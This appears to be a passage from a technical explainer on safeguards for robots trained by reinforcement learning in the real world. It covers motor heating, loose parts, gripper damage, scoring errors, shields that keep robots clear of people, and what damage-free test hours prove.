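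A motor can overheat without ever exceeding its current limit. Suppose a motor can carry 1 A continuously, but an engineer sets the limit at 2 A so that the robot can make short, strong movements. The heat depends on the average of the squared current, so a policy that uses 2 A for a quarter of the time and no current otherwise produces as much heat as a steady 1 A. A policy that uses 2 A for half the time produces twice as much, and the motor may eventually overheat. A temperature sensor or a running average of the squared current would detect this.

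*Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how strongly motor heating depends on the way a robot moves. The Go2-W has four legs with wheels at the ends. At 1 m/s under the manufacturer's controller, its hottest motor reached 84 °C after 34 minutes, and the robot stopped. Under a learned policy, the temperature levelled off at about 60 °C. Obstacles can add to the load. On an outdoor course, the robot's wheels became entangled with another robot's, and its motors kept exerting torque until it came free.

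Motor temperature also depends on the surrounding air, so a current limit that works in winter may be too high in summer. The Go2-W's outdoor runs took place at 7 to 13 °C in December, after preliminary runs at 25 to 27 °C in October. If a motor levels off 50 °C above the air temperature, it reaches 60 °C on a 10 °C day and 76 °C on a 26 °C day.

Loose parts are hard to detect because a screw can loosen for hours before any measurement changes. *Berkeley Humanoid* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports 38 outdoor falls by a two-legged robot that weighs 16 kg and stands 0.85 m tall. The only damage was two hardware failures, which the researchers traced to loose screws and glue. After most falls, they had the robot running again within 3 to 5 seconds.

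The metal structure and gears survived the falls, so the weak point was the joins between parts. The team had also routed most of the cables through the hollow centres of the joints, because rubbing and vibration tear exposed cables. But the policy was trained in a simulator, and the falls happened while people were testing and debugging the robot, so someone was there to notice the loose parts. An unattended robot might have kept running until a part came off.

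### Damaged objects and wrong scores

A force limit that protects the robot may not protect what it is holding. A gripper can crush an object without triggering a force sensor at the wrist, because its two fingers push in opposite directions and the forces cancel. A torque limit on the gripper prevents this only if the limit suits the object, since a grip that holds a metal pin can break an egg. A robot that repeatedly practises plugging in the same part may also wear out the socket, even if every insertion is gentle.

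An error in the scoring program can ruin training without damaging anything. For example, a program might recognise every success but also count 2% of failures as successes. If the policy succeeds in 5% of its attempts early in training, 1,000 attempts include 50 real successes and 19 false ones, so more than a quarter of the recorded successes are false.

The algorithm reinforces failures that the program wrongly records as successes, just as it reinforces real successes. If the program makes this error every time the robot fails in a particular way, the policy could reach a recorded success rate of 100% without ever completing the task. None of the safety limits would trigger, because the movements are harmless.

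A second camera view can reduce false successes, as in ENPIRE's zip-tie task. But Xiao and colleagues used identical scoring programs for all the robots working on a task, so one error could have misled the whole fleet. A person can detect such errors by watching a random sample of the recorded successes. If 19 of 69 recorded successes are false, a sample of ten will include at least one of them about 96% of the time.

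### People and moving obstacles

Limiting where the robot can move doesn't protect someone who walks into the area where it's allowed to move. If nobody needs to be there during training, a locked door or a *light curtain* is the simplest solution. A light curtain is a row of light beams around the workspace, and the robot stops when something interrupts a beam.

A robot that shares its space with people needs a safeguard that takes their movements into account. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, by Thumm and Althoff, presents a *shield*, a program that makes sure the robot can stop before a person comes within reach. The policy chooses a new target for the joints about every 200 milliseconds, and the shield checks the motion every 4 milliseconds. Like Kiemel and Kröger's collision check for fixed obstacles, the shield always keeps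 an approved braking motion in reserve. It also calculates all the space the person's body could reach before the robot has stopped, and allows the next short piece of motion only if the robot would stay out of that space.

The calculation assumes that no part of the person moves faster than 2 m/s, a figure from an international standard. Each of the robot's joints turns at up to v = 2 rad/s. In an emergency, it brakes at up to a = 10 rad/s², and the braking can build up at a rate of j = 400 rad/s³. A joint at top speed therefore needs

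t = v/a + a/j = 0.2 + 0.025 = 0.225 s

to stop. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers 45 cm in that time, so the shield has to keep at least this distance, plus the robot's own travel and a margin for measurement error. A hand moving at 3 m/s covers 68 cm and could reach the robot while it is still moving.

The shield also needs a measurement of the person's position with a known maximum error. Its guarantee doesn't cover a person the sensors miss, or one whose position they measure less accurately than the engineer assumed.

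Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, using recorded movements of a person working at the robot's table. When the robot had to reach random positions, a policy without the shield hit the person in about 20% of episodes. With the shield, the robot never hit the person while it was moving. Both policies reached their targets about 65% of the time. In another 10% of episodes, the person walked into the robot after it had stopped, which the shield can't prevent.

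In a second test, the person stood in the direct path to the target. Only the policy with the shield learned to go around the person, probably because collisions kept ending the other policy's episodes early.

Requiring the robot to stop before any contact is too strict for tasks such as handing over a tool, so *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) includes a mode that slows the robot to 5 mm/s before contact.

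*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer version of the shield that allows faster contact if the robot can't trap the person against something. The paper cites experiments in which serious skin injuries required impacts 5 to 20 times faster when the body was free to move than when it was trapped. The shield limits the robot's kinetic energy before contact, because a robot that brakes only after sensing a collision is too slow to reduce the first peak of force much.

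This version assumes that people move no faster than 1.6 m/s, that they don't actively move into a harmful contact, and that the program has data on every surface that could trap them. These assumptions are reasonable for trained workers in a known room, but less so for a visitor who doesn't expect the robot to be running.

A robot that can always stop may still be hit by a moving object. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) simulated an arm that made random movements and could always brake in time to avoid hitting itself or the table. A moving obstacle still collided with it after 14 to 32 seconds on average, because the arm stopped but didn't get out of the way.

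They then trained a backup policy to dodge. Before each movement, a program simulated the next two seconds to check that the backup policy could still prevent a collision. In a scene with a person reaching for random points, the average time to a collision was 72 seconds. When the program had those points in advance, the average was more than 2,000 seconds. The check therefore depended on predicting the person's movements accurately. Thumm and Althoff avoid this by allowing for every movement the person could make up to the speed limit, but their robot has to stop more often.

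### What a clean run proves

A night without damage is weaker evidence than it seems. If damaging events happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean run:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

If a robot runs for a 12-hour night without damage, the 95% upper bound on its rate of damaging events is 3/12 per hour, or one every four hours. A robot with that failure rate would still get through about one night in twenty undamaged.

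| Clean hours | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 12, one night | One event in 4 hours |
| 21, the full Virginia Tech training run | One event in 7 hours |
| 145, the Atari robot's games | One event in 48 hours |
| 3,000 | One event in 1,000 hours |

The Virginia Tech team trained several policies, so their total evidence is somewhat stronger than it looks in the table. For the Atari robot, Javed and colleagues counted hours without human intervention, which isn't quite the same as hours without damage.

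An engineer needs about 3,000 hours of operation without damage to show that damage happens less than once in 1,000 hours. That takes 125 days with one robot or about 16 days with eight. If one damaging event occurs, the total rises to about 4,740 hours, or 25 days with eight robots.

Failure rates often aren't constant, because parts wear out. *System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (2026) describes a robot whose minor hardware errors became noticeably more frequent after about 20,000 seconds (5.6 hours) of continuous operation. Hardware problems, such as imprecise grasps, caused 11 of its 20 recorded failures, and errors in perception or reasoning caused the other 9. If eight robots split 3,000 hours of testing equally, each runs for only 375 hours, so the test can't reveal a gearbox that wears out after 500 hours.

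The risk also changes as the policy learns. Most hours of a long run come after the untrained policy's wild movements, so they provide little evidence about the risk at the start. To show that fewer than one in 100 new training runs damages the robot in its first hour, an engineer would need to start about 300 runs with untrained policies and see no damage in the first hour of any of them.

Engineers can test safeguards in minutes rather than months by causing a fault on purpose. For example, an engineer could shift the encoder reading by 0.1 rad in software, with the current turned down and someone at the emergency switch, and see whether any safeguard reacts. This method tests only the faults somebody has thought of.

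### Matching failures to safeguards

The last column lists measures that work independently of the safeguards that miss the failure.

| Failure | Safeguards that can miss it | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The position encoder slips | Learning boundary, position stop limit | A second encoder, a mechanical limit switch |
| Parts wear out slowly | Limits on current, position and force | A regular test motion, inspection by a person |
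| A motor overheats within its current limit | Current cap, supply limit | A temperature sensor, a running average of the squared current |
| Screws or glue come loose | Limits on current, position and force | Inspection, sometimes a test motion |
| The gripper crushes an object | Force sensor at the wrist | A gripper torque limit that suits the object |
| The scoring program counts failures as successes | All limits on the robot's motion | A second camera view, a person who checks a sample of recordings |
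| A person walks in | Position bounds, force stop | A locked door, a light curtain, a shield that tracks people |
| A moving object hits the stopped robot | Position bounds, braking | A barrier, a backup policy that dodges |
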